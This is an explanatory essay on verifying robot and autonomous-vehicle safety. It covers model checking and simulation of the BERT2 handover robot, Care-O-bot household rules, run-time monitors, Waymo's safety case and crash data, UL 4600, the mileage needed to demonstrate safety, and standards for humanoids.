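Model checking tests a formula against every possible course of events in a simplified description of the system. For BERT2, this description was about 300 lines long, with separate parts for the person, the robot, the sensors and a clock. Each part is in one of a limited number of states, such as "waiting" or "grasping the object", and rules determine which state can come next. If the next state is uncertain, the rule gives each possibility a probability. A program called PRISM works out every state the whole model can reach, then calculates the probability that the formula is true. The final model had 15,623 states. Once PRISM had built it, each check took less than a minute on a laptop.

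The researchers had no measurements of the sensors at first, so they assumed that each was right 95% of the time. They also assumed that the person always looked, gripped and pulled correctly. With these assumptions, PRISM calculated a 99.9995% probability of a successful handover, far above the factory target.

The figure was so high because the modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds. If it took the three readings together, all would be right 86% of the time, and the chance of failing six times in a row would be less than 1 in 100,000.

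### Generating tests in simulation

A simulator can run the robot's real control program and include physical details that the model leaves out, such as the object's weight. But it can't try every possibility, so the choice of tests matters. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) adapts a method that microchip designers use. One program generates tests, and another acts them out by moving a virtual head and hand. A third checks whether the robot meets its requirements, and a fourth records how much of the robot's code has run and which requirements the tests have triggered. Engineers then generate more tests to fill the gaps in coverage.

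Each test begins as a list of the person's actions, such as starting the robot, waiting, saying "ready" and looking at the object. Software then fills in details such as the exact angle of the head. Araiza-Illan and colleagues chose some lists entirely at random. In a second set, the person always started the robot and the other actions were random. For a third set, they used a model checker to find a sequence of actions that led to a particular situation, such as the robot releasing the object. They kept the person's actions from that sequence and discarded the robot's, so that the robot's responses in the test came from its real program.

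None of the 200 random and partly random tests reached the code that releases the object, because the simulated person never did everything right in the right order. Just four model-based tests triggered all five requirements.

However, the random tests caught problems that the others missed. A follow-up paper, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), listed 33 combinations of what the person and the robot might do. Thirteen of these should be impossible if the program is correct. One hundred random tests reached seven of the other 20 combinations, and 340 model-based tests reached 18. The model-based tests missed cases where the person never started the robot, or started it but didn't say they were ready.

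In a separate batch, the gripper closed with the simulated person's hand within 5 cm of it in 2 of the 46 random tests that triggered the check. In one of the batch's four model-based tests, the robot hit the simulated person at more than 250 mm per second, a limit based on the standard for industrial robots. The robot's hand exceeded that speed at some point in all 204 tests, so the designers had a clear fault to fix.

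Later work made the simulated people more lifelike. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) compared model checking with software agents that have beliefs, goals and plans, using a manufacturing task and a home-care task. The agents were easier to specify and took less computing than model checking. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find agent behaviour that increased coverage. Engineers still had to write the agents, so the tests could still miss a habit that nobody had thought of.

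### Where the three sources disagreed

Webster and colleagues compared the model, the simulator and experiments with people, and investigated every large disagreement. They call this corroborative verification and validation.

| Source, in order | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First model | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Experiment with people | 88 of 100 |
| Adjusted simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
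| Final model | 88.0% |

The first simulation did worse than the model because the robot sometimes dropped the object before reaching the person, a possibility the model didn't include. The simulator's automatic check for a successful handover would also have missed these drops, because it started only after the sensors had indicated that the person was ready. The researchers noticed the problem by watching some early simulations, and changed the check to start when the robot grasped the object.

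The simulator was wrong too. The simulated robot dropped the object 20% of the time, but the real robot dropped it only three times in 100 trials of picking it up and carrying it. The simulator had been using placeholder values for properties such as the object's mass.

In the main experiment, ten adults each took the object from the robot ten times, after practising until they had succeeded three times in a row. In seven of the 12 failures, the robot didn't detect the person's pull. In three it lost track of the object, and in two the object was dropped. Each participant succeeded between six and ten times. If the 100 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 80% to 93%, so the robot met the laboratory target but probably not the factory one. Researchers who had relied on the first model alone would have approved the robot for the factory.

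The model still gave almost 100% after the researchers added the measured sensor errors, which led them to a less obvious fault. The pressure sensor had failed in 7.1% of handovers, but the model applied that rate to each reading and let the robot try again. Allowing only one reading per handover reduced the result to 90.0%, and adding the risk of a drop reduced it further to 88.2%.

The last small reduction, to 88.0%, came from a crash that the researchers had seen only in simulation. In one of the 500 runs of the adjusted simulator, the robot's motion planner took too long to respond, and the control program stopped because it could not handle the delay. If the real robot crashed at the same rate, the chance of seeing the crash in 100 trials with people would have been only 18%. The researchers accept that it may never happen on the real robot, but they kept it in the model as a precaution.

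### How much the final agreement proves

Webster and colleagues argue that agreement between three methods justifies more confidence than the experiment alone. The disagreements were valuable, since each one led the researchers to a specific fault. The final agreement is much weaker evidence, because they had adjusted the model and the simulator to match the experiment.

We can reproduce the final model's result by multiplying the chances that the pressure sensor works, the location sensor works, the robot keeps its grip and the program doesn't crash:

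0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three numbers come from the experiment with people, so the result was bound to be close to the experiment's 88%. The researchers also tuned the simulator to match the experiment, lowering the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the pressure sensor failed about as often as it had with people. They acknowledge that the close match overstates the simulator's accuracy. A better test would be to predict the success rate for new people or a heavier object, and then run the experiment.

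The success rate also doesn't measure safety. In ten of the 12 failures, the robot kept hold of the object, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. A robot that failed half as often could be more dangerous if all its failures were drops.

### When the person isn't ready

The researchers also checked the other requirements but did not try to make the three sources agree. The table shows how often the robot met four of these requirements.

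| Requirement | Final model | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release unless the person is ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never triggered |
| Release if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Stay below 250 mm per second within 10 cm of a person | Not modelled | Never triggered | 90 of 90 |

The first row contains almost no evidence about people who aren't ready, because every participant in the experiment was ready every time, and so was the person in the model. A modelled robot that ignored its sensors and let go shortly after the person spoke would probably have passed too.

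The 53 passes in simulation depend on the researchers' definition of "ready", which counted the person as ready when the sensors reported it. The simulated person was always ready, so the robot probably held on to the object wrongly in these cases. (The adjusted simulation's 32 pressure errors and 21 location errors also add up to 53.) The same definition explains why the robot passed the second requirement every time in simulation but not with people. Such a check can show that the program responds correctly to its sensors, but not that the sensors are right about the person.

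The dangerous error is a sensor reporting that someone is ready when they aren't. The final model gives this error a probability of zero because the experiment could not have produced it. Suppose a person looks at the object and rests a hand on it without taking its weight, and the pressure sensor wrongly reports a pull in 5% of readings. If the robot takes one reading, there is a 5% chance that it drops the object. If it takes ten and lets go as soon as one is positive, the chance is 40%. Repeated readings would help people who are ready get the object, but would cause more drops for people who aren't. Before using them to raise the 88% success rate, an engineer would need to test the robot with people who weren't ready.

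Real workers are also less predictable than the participants, eight of whom were roboticists or robotics students. The model includes a probability that the person gets bored or distracted, but the researchers set this probability to zero because they were studying someone trying to complete the task.

The robot broke the third requirement when it moved back to its starting position too fast, and the researchers recommended a speed limit for that movement. (Their text gives 78 violations in the experiment, but their table shows 78 passes and 20 failures, which fits their description of the problem as occasional.)

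### Household rules in a furnished test house

A home robot has many tasks that can interfere with one another. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) checked the rules that control Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with an arm and a tray. The robot operates in a three-bedroom house at the University of Hertfordshire, where more than 50 sensors detect things such as an open fridge or someone sitting on the sofa. Care-O-bot chooses what to do using 31 default rules, one of which is to lower its tray if the tray is raised and empty.

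The researchers translated the rules into a model and checked four requirements. Under the first two, the robot must eventually go to the kitchen or the sofa if the resident sends it there. If she has been watching television for an hour, it must come and offer to watch with her. At 5 p.m., it must register that her medicine is due.

The result depends on what the modelled resident can do, so the team tried four versions of her. The first chose between six options each hour, including doing nothing. The second repeated 21 hours of a real person's recorded activities in the house, because the full log of more than four days was too large to check. The third chose from 26 activities. The fourth could also do several things at once, such as sitting at the table, eating and taking medicine, which gave 133 combinations. This model had more than 4 million states, and each check took about 15 minutes.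 The team found no errors with any version.

That is strong evidence about the rules if the model's assumptions hold, but one assumption is that every sensor is always right. The medicine requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the formula only requires that the robot eventually *believe* the medicine is due. A robot that believed this but never told anyone would pass.

In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues checked the same rules with a model that included more interruptions. The doorbell could ring and the fridge could be left open at any time. The model also included the robot's priorities: 40 for going to the kitchen, 60 for warning about the fridge and 70 for answering the doorbell. Either of the last two tasks could interrupt the trip to the kitchen. With these additions, the researchers could no longer prove any of the properties they had proved in their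 preliminary model, in which the doorbell never rang.

This doesn't necessarily mean the robot has a fault. The resident may well want it to answer the door first. The requirement might also fail only if more urgent events keep interrupting the robot forever, which wouldn't happen in a real house. A model checker can produce an example of a failure, which an engineer can use to decide whether to change the rules, the model or the requirement. The researchers did prove the narrower property that the robot will finish its fridge warning once it starts, because nothing can interrupt that task.

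### Controllers that learn

People wrote the programs for both robots and could read them. BERT2's control program had about 210 statements, arranged as a sequence of states that was fairly easy to turn into a model. A learned policy stores its behaviour in the numbers inside a neural network, so engineers have no list of rules to translate into a model. They can still model the person and the task, but a proof would depend on assumptions about what the network does.

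Code coverage also becomes almost useless, because a network usually runs the same code whatever the camera images show, so a single test could cover nearly all of it. Measuring which combinations of human and robot actions the tests cover remains useful, because it doesn't depend on how the controller works. The BERT2 team planned to extend its tests to robots that learn.

Engineers can also use a run-time monitor, a program that checks requirements while the robot works. The BERT2 checks could be adapted for this. They wait for an event, such as the gripper closing, and then test a condition, such as the distance to the person's hand. The researchers used them on recordings of the experiments as well as in simulation. A speed monitor needs only the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, so it would work equally well with a learned policy. But it would have to react quickly, because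 a robot's hand moving at 250 mm per second covers 10 cm in 0.4 seconds. It would also need reliable measurements, and Webster and colleagues recommend sensors independent of the robot's own.

The newer detectors described earlier, SAFE (2025), FailureSpot (2026) and VLA-FAIL (2026), check for failure at the task instead. They might miss a robot that completes a handover while moving dangerously fast. A robot could also stay within every speed limit but never let go of the object. A robot that has learned to hand over objects would therefore need both kinds of monitor, and engineers would still have to test how often each one misses a problem.

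### Whether verification changes people's trust

Webster and colleagues present their method as a way to demonstrate that a robot is trustworthy. Dixon and colleagues suggest that model checking, together with experiments, also helps convince users of this. The BERT2 experiment gives evidence for only the first claim, because it counted successful handovers and didn't compare trust between people who had and hadn't seen the verification results.

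The effect would probably depend on what people were told. A company could have used the first model to advertise BERT2 as "formally verified". A buyer who took the model's result literally would have expected about one failure in 200,000 handovers, but about one in eight failed in the experiment. It would be much more useful to tell the buyer that "it worked 88 times out of 100, and most failures happened when people pulled too gently", because the buyer would then know to pull harder.

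Accurate information may not change what people do. In Victor's driving experiment, some people hit an object in the road even though the researchers had explained the car's limits to them. To test whether verification evidence affects behavior, researchers could tell one group that the handover robot was "formally verified", give another the success rates for gentle and firm pulls, and tell a third nothing. They could then record how hard people pulled and whether they kept a second hand under the object.

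## Safety cases and standards for driverless cars and humanoids

The handover experiments produced a success rate for BERT2, but someone would still have to decide whether that rate was high enough to let the robot near the public. Companies that build driverless cars support such decisions with a safety case, which can combine results from model checking, simulation, track tests and ordinary driving.

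### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one use. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

Suppose a company claims its robotaxi is acceptably safe around people who cross outside a crosswalk, on dry streets with a 35 mph limit. At that speed, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop. The company's engineers might write the following safety case.

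| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a person at least 40 metres away | Recordings of 2,000 real encounters | Few of them were at night |
| It allows for the person stepping into the road | Simulated crossings | The simulated people all walk at a steady pace |
| It stops within 25 metres | Track tests with a dummy | The test car had new tyres |

The argument is that a car that sees someone 40 metres away and needs 25 metres to stop has 15 metres to spare. But even if all three smaller claims are true of encounters in the open, the car could still hit someone who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. To cover that case, the engineers would also need to claim that the car slows to about 20 mph beside anything that could hide a person.

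Writing the second claim might also have exposed the fault in Uber's software, which never assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. But a safety case helps only if someone thinks of the right claim and looks hard for evidence against it.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It doesn't set a pass mark for braking or detection. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Philip Koopman, the engineer who led UL 4600's development, as saying "We're not standardizing the product". According to UL, he described the standard as requirements and lessons that inform what goes into a safety case.

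The first edition of UL 4600 appeared in April 2020 and ran to 281 pages. The third added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard's approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because a company can replace a sensor without waiting for a committee to rewrite a test. But two companies could both follow UL 4600 and accept very different levels of risk.

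### Waymo's method

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case, but Waymo has not published the case itself. The overall goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk to remain.

For each way of testing the car, Waymo sets an acceptance criterion, a condition the results must meet. The safety case then has to support the claims that the criterion is reasonable and that the evidence credibly shows the car meets it. Waymo's staff write the argument in a table with columns for the evidence, its limitations and the alternatives they rejected. They added the last two columns to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to collect only favourable evidence.

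One of these tests puts the car only in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver pulling out in front of it. Waymo compares the car with a computer model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already watching the hazard. The car has to do at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios. The comparison is demanding, but Waymo needs other tests for mistakes that its own car might make first.

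*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a new version of its software. They include predicted collision rates, cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car gets stuck and blocks traffic. The paper gives no numerical targets. It says industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks after discussing more precisely what to measure.

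The specialist responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve the software for some cities first or cap the miles the fleet may drive. No single criterion decides the outcome, so the board can use its judgement, but outsiders have a harder time telling what result would have stopped a release. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

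### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much driving it would take to assess driverless cars by counting deaths on the road instead of making a safety case. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If the car is only as safe as the benchmark, F is 0.0000000109. To be 95% confident that the car is at least that safe, we need so many miles that a car at the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them without a death:

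(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover these 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the benchmark rate means 8.8 billion miles.

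The target also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes. If we remove that share from the death rate, as a rough stand-in for sober drivers, the target rises from 275 million to about 466 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before selling or deploying them. A reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody would put a car on the road knowing nothing about it. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much the test miles add to the confidence engineers already have.

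Suppose a car's true rate is either 0.5 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. Engineers who were 90% sure of the lower rate before the drive can now be 98% sure, while those who were 50% sure can be 82% sure. A good safety case therefore lets engineers be more confident after the same number of miles, but only if their earlier confidence was justified.

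### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo's mileage doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong. The benchmark also covers motorways and country roads, which differ greatly from Waymo's city streets. And Waymo drove its miles with many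 versions of its software, so the total doesn't show how safe any single version is.

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare now.

| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

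The first two rows come from Waymo's own analysis. Since people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo raised the human injury figure, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%. The serious-injury comparison doesn't use this correction, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers.

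The main independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers four cities. Smart Cities Dive gives the two rates in the table. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the study covered 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Even an independent check depends on what companies disclose. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator's mileage was available, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

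Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the study included no freeway driving, and that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt.

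*Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The whole explanation may be that a careful driver can avoid her own mistakes more easily than other people's. It's also possible that drivers behind a robotaxi sometimes don't expect it to brake. Crash counts can't show which explanation is right, but a study of what those drivers expected could.

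Critics object that the comparison sets new cars full of expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection weakens the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in an equally modern car. It matters less to pedestrians, because they encounter the real mix of cars and drivers.

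There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on these streets. The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive, and none of this evidence applies to other companies' cars.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered operators of automated cars to report their crashes, including minor ones. Infobae counts 797 reports involving Waymo in six months. Many reported collisions are slight. In 41% of Waymo's (leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion, and the institute wants standardized national data on crashes and mileage.

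Waymo told the US government in 2021 that regulation should begin with companies certifying their own safety cases. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a larger role, requiring it to authorize vehicles before they can legally drive themselves. The Act calls for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons. A company commits an offence under the Act if it withholds safety information or gives false information. As of 2025, the British government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

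The UN body UNECE has been preparing a regulation that many countries could share. The draft its working party approved in January 2026 would require a safety case, physical tests, monitoring after release and an audit of how the company manages safety. Favarò and colleagues' 2023 paper describes an earlier UNECE proposal under which auditors would also assess whether a company's simulations were credible. That check is useful because a simulator can behave differently from the real robot, as BERT2's did when it dropped objects far more often.

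### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Standards for robots that operate around people are mostly based on the assumption that stopping a robot makes it safer. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces that use them. A typical industrial arm is bolted to the floor, and when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power and brakes hold the joints still. ISO 13482 covers robots that give people non-medical help, such as a wheeled robot that fetches things around the house. A robot like this can usually stand safely with its motors off too.

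A two-legged humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power. If it fell like a rigid 1.7-metre pole tipping over from its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the speed limit the BERT2 team set near people. A real robot would crumple and probably land more slowly, but a 60-kilogram metal robot could still badly injure a child.

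The robot could instead crouch or sit before its power goes off. This takes a second or two and requires working motors, sensors and software, any of which may be the reason for the stop. Crouching could also hurt someone whose arm is caught in the robot's knee. The safest response depends on what has gone wrong and where people are, so a single red button that always does the same thing isn't enough.

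ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Koetsier reported in October that companies expected to have humanoids working without fences within 18 months, but that the safety standards were nowhere near ready (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, 2026). Buyers therefore have little reason to count on a finished standard before the first robots arrive.

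Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. They also point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right would still make 100 mistakes daily.

By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testing is more practical here than it is for cars. To show with 95% confidence that such a robot makes fewer than one mistake in a million movements, its makers would need about 3 million movements without a mistake. A hundred robots could complete them in three days, but the tests would have to include children, pets and clutter. Rare injuries would also take much longer to measure than ordinary mistakes.

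In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or social questions. Sárosi also notes that perceived safety and users' trust affect how safe a robot is in practice.

### Whether the rules test what people understand

A robot can meet every physical requirement and still surprise the person next to it, and few of these rules require a check for that. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) covers interactions with people who aren't operating the vehicle, so a safety case should consider pedestrians, but a company can do that without measuring what they expect the vehicle to do. Waymo's twelve criteria include foreseeable misuse and how the car behaves near pedestrians, yet none requires testing whether pedestrians can tell what the car is about to do.

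Britain's Act comes closer in one respect, by restricting marketing that could confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself. California's dispute with Tesla over the name "Autopilot" is about the same issue.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, deals more directly with explanation. It sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. At one level, users can ask a robot why it just did something, and at a higher level they can ask what it would do in a given situation. This could help people calibrate their trust. For example, the dishwasher's owner could ask how it would handle wine glasses before she loaded any. But an assessor can confirm that the robot answers without checking whether the owner understood the answer or whether it was true of her kitchen.

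Standards for how humanoids signal intent need more work because people will read their movements as human. A nod could mean that the humanoid has heard an instruction, agrees with it, or can do the task. An IEEE study group on humanoids recommended in 2025 that new standards cover interaction with people as well as balance. Like the shared signals proposed for home robots, a standard nod or raised hand would need testing with people who had never encountered the robot.

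### Companies that write their own cases

Favarò and colleagues argue that a safety case can build public trust. New technology needs a consensus on how much risk is acceptable, and a company that explains its reasoning gives other people something specific to challenge. Crash totals alone aren't enough, because a safety case has to predict risk and the totals come only after people have been exposed to it.

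An obvious objection to safety cases is that the company writes the argument, chooses the targets and decides whether it has met them. At Waymo, the people who write the case work separately from those who run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them are internal. UL 4600 also lets companies assess themselves. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) records that the standard's second edition changed "self-audit" to "self-assessment", a more accurate term for a company checking its own work. Koopman similarly says that company dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and traffic jams.

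Separate teams and a column for counter-arguments probably catch some mistakes. But they can't reassure someone who suspects the company would release the software anyway, because she can't see the targets or the results that fell short. If she trusts the car because a safety case exists, without knowing what is in it, her trust depends little on how safe the car is.

Companies could make their safety cases easier to check without publishing confidential designs. Suppose an operator had to file its predicted injury-crash rate with a regulator before each release, and predicted 0.7 crashes per million miles. It should then have about 7 in the next 10 million miles, a distance Waymo covers in less than three weeks at its recent pace. If it had 15 or more, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the prediction were right, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the prediction and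 the argument behind it.
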